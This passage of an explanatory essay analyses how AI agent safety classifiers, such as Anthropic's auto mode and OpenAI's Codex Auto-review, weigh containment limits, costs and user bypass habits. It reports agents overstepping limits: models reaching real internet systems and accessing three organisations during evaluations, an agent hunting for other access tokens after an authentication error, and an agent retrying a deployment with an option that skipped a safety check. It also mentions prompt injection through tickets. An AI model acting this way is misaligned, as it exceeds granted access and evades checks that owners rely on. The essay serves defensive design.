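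Anthropic also gives examples of "allow" rules a company might add. One permits deployment to a staging area because it is isolated from production and resets every night. Another permits writing to a storage bucket whose contents expire after seven days. Each rule relaxes the check for one kind of action because of a specific limit. The nightly reset makes a broken deployment less worrying, but it doesn't justify letting the agent email real customers from the staging area, because a reset can't recall an email.

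The rule on private code repositories makes this distinction explicit, applying the third position to visibility. If a repository is known to be private, the classifier accepts it as a destination for confidential material, but never for personal data or secrets such as passwords. A private repository limits how far a confidential design can spread, but everyone with access to the repository could use a password they found there.

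Anthropic's rules also have an order of precedence. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action whatever the user asked for, while an allow rule or a specific request from the user can override a "soft deny" rule. The shop owner could use an allow rule to exempt refunds under her tested cap from a soft deny rule, and keep a hard deny rule against sending one customer's data to another. But the classifier is a model interpreting rules written in prose, so it can misapply even a hard deny rule. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a permission rule, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

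Anthropic's guide to Claude in Chrome is closer to the first position. Besides purchases and permanent deletions, it prohibits Claude from creating accounts, handling sensitive card or identity data, modifying system files and following instructions it finds in emails or web pages. These prohibitions apply regardless of the user's permissions, and the guide makes no exception for restricted accounts. Such a rule doesn't depend on an account's limits, so a mistake about those limits can't affect it. But it also blocks many harmless actions, probably including the shop's $40 refund.

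OpenAI's Codex appears to relax its checks far more, because Auto-review doesn't check anything the sandbox already permits. That is reasonable when the sandbox holds copies of code and has no network access, since most damage inside it is easy to repair.

Copying that arrangement to the shop would be a mistake, because a boundary justifies skipping review only if it limits every serious harm that permitted actions could cause. The server already refuses actions outside the restricted account's permissions, so a reviewer that checked only those would have little to do. It should review the actions the account permits, especially the messages.

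### Limits that exist only on paper

The classifier may be told about a limit that is not in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its models' hacking ability in which the models were told they had no internet access. But some of the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that ran the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model reached real systems on the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

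Because of the false claim, the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, at least at first, and Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models. Anthropic wrote that running tests this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that those safeguards would have blocked what the models did. The earliest incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until a review in July.

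The shop owner can include this kind of error in the cost rule. Let f be the chance that the refund cap doesn't work. The harm of wrongly approving a bulk refund is then

H = (1 − f) × $500 + f × $20,000

If f is 1%, H is $695 and the threshold falls from 0.99% to 0.71%. If f is 10%, H is $2,450 and the threshold is 0.20%. A 10% chance that the cap fails therefore removes about four-fifths of the extra leniency, so an hour spent testing the cap is quite valuable.

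The stated limit can also be out of date. Suppose the owner raises the cap to $5,000 for the January sales and forgets to update the classifier. The threshold for a possible bulk refund should now be 0.1%, but the classifier still uses 0.99%. It would be better for ordinary software to read the current cap from the shop's server at the start of each session. If the site doesn't offer a way to do that, the owner's statement could expire after, say, a month, and the classifier would then assume there is no cap unless she confirms it.

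### Who may state the limit

The classifier shouldn't rely on the agent's own claim that its account is restricted. An agent trying to finish its task has an incentive to describe its account as harmless, and an attacker can write a ticket that instructs it to do so. Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's own text, so a sentence such as "This account can only refund $500" would at least have no effect on its verdict.

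The claim can also come from less obvious sources. Auto mode ignores classifier settings in the project folder, because a contributor could otherwise add rules in their own favour. But it does read CLAUDE.md, which is often kept in that folder and may be editable by other people. An owner would do better to state an account's limits in her personal settings.

Claude Code can also draft the environment entries for her, using the project's documentation and configuration files and the hosts and command names from recent sessions. She can only accept or discard the draft as a whole. This saves time, but if a README file wrongly describes a database as disposable, the draft might repeat the error. She should check every claim about containment against the system itself, because she is responsible for each claim in a draft she accepts.

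For the shop, the most reliable source on the cap is the server that enforces it, followed by the owner if she has tried to exceed the cap. A screenshot of the settings page is weaker evidence because the page is in the agent's browser, and an agent that can edit any part of the page may be able to change what the screenshot shows.

### What relaxation costs

Two layers also protect less if one is loosened because the other is there. For illustration, suppose again that 2 in 1,000 sessions are bad, and that in each bad session the agent tries to refund as much as the account allows. Suppose also that the normal classifier misses 17% of these attempts and a relaxed one misses half. The 17% is the share of real overeager actions that auto mode missed in Anthropic's first tests, and it comes from coding.

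| Expected loss from refunds per 1,000 sessions | Owner's account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| Classifier misses 50% | $20,000 | $500 |
| Classifier misses 17% | $6,800 | $170 |

Relaxing the classifier in the restricted account costs the owner $330 per 1,000 sessions. At $5 per wrong block, the change must prevent 66 wrong blocks to break even. If the classifier checks 20 harmless actions per session and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, as auto mode did in the same tests, it makes 80 wrong blocks per 1,000 sessions. Relaxing it would therefore save money only if it prevented more than 66 of those 80. In the owner's own session, the same change would cost $13,200 per 1,000 sessions, while preventing all 80 wrong blocks would save only $400.

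These sums assume that the two layers fail independently. If the owner relaxes the classifier because of the cap, and the cap doesn't work, she is in the left-hand column with the relaxed classifier. She may also relax the classifier because refunds are capped, then later raise the cap because a classifier checks the refunds.

The case for relaxing the classifier depends on C as well as H. Anthropic reports that after a wrong block in auto mode, Claude usually retries once and finds another way. If that retry costs 10 cents instead of $5, the threshold under the cap is 0.02%, slightly stricter than the threshold in the owner's session at $5 per wrong block. An owner whose agent recovers well from blocks therefore gains little from a lenient classifier, however small her refund cap is.

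### Why needless blocks still matter

The best reply to these objections is that people often turn off protections that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues list what Codex users did when approval requests interrupted them too often. Some switched to full access, which removes the sandbox's limits on the agent. Others wrote broad exceptions, and a sizeable minority at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that launches another copy of Codex with its protections off.

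Anthropic similarly reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Both companies were explaining why they had built an automated reviewer, and their figures cover requests for approval, not wrong blocks by a classifier. But a person may react the same way when a classifier blocks a refund. Claude in Chrome has a mode in which nothing checks the agent's actions automatically. If needless blocks on refunds lead the owner to choose a setting like that, she also loses the check on messages, which carry most of her remaining risk. Some leniency about capped refunds might be worth $330 if it keeps her from turning off all the checks.

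This supports a narrow exception, not a generally relaxed classifier. OpenAI advises Codex users to "fix the boundary first" when too many routine actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. A Codex user might let the agent write to one more folder. The shop owner could have the server approve refunds under $40 by a fixed rule, say for parcels that the courier has marked as lost, and leave the classifier as strict as before about the rest. The rule doesn't require judging what she meant, and the wording of a ticket can't change the courier's records.

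OpenAI keeps its overrides narrow too. A user who disagrees with a refusal by Auto-review can approve that exact action for one retry, but the approval doesn't extend to similar actions later. Auto-review still checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### After a refusal

A restricted account can also be a reason for a stricter verdict. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began systematically searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, without asking for permission. Auto mode blocks this because those tokens may have been issued for a different task. In another case, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

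A refusal alone is weak evidence of trouble. An agent may request a $510 refund because it has lost count of the day's total, or get an error because its token expired during ordinary work. Renewing the same token with the same scope is fine, but looking for a different, stronger credential is more concerning. In a browser, the agent might do this by opening the saved passwords, creating a new API token, or searching the owner's mailbox for a password reset link.

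Such a search changes both sides of the cost rule. Suppose half of bad sessions include a search for other credentials after a refusal, and only 1% of other sessions do. If 2 in 1,000 sessions are bad, the search raises the chance that this one is bad from 0.2% to about 9%. It also undermines the reason for leniency, because the owner's credentials aren't subject to the agent's $500 cap. H goes back to $20,000 and the threshold to 0.025%, so the classifier should block the search and judge later actions by the limits of whatever credential the agent may have found.

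Restricted accounts will produce more of these moments because the server refuses more of their requests, and Yang and colleagues found that models try to use higher privileges more often after a tool fails. OpenAI's Auto-review is meant to block probing for credentials, tokens or cookies, and after a refusal it tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the server's refusals, but it does receive the agent's next command, and a command that searches every configuration file for tokens is hard to justify when the owner asked for replies to customers.
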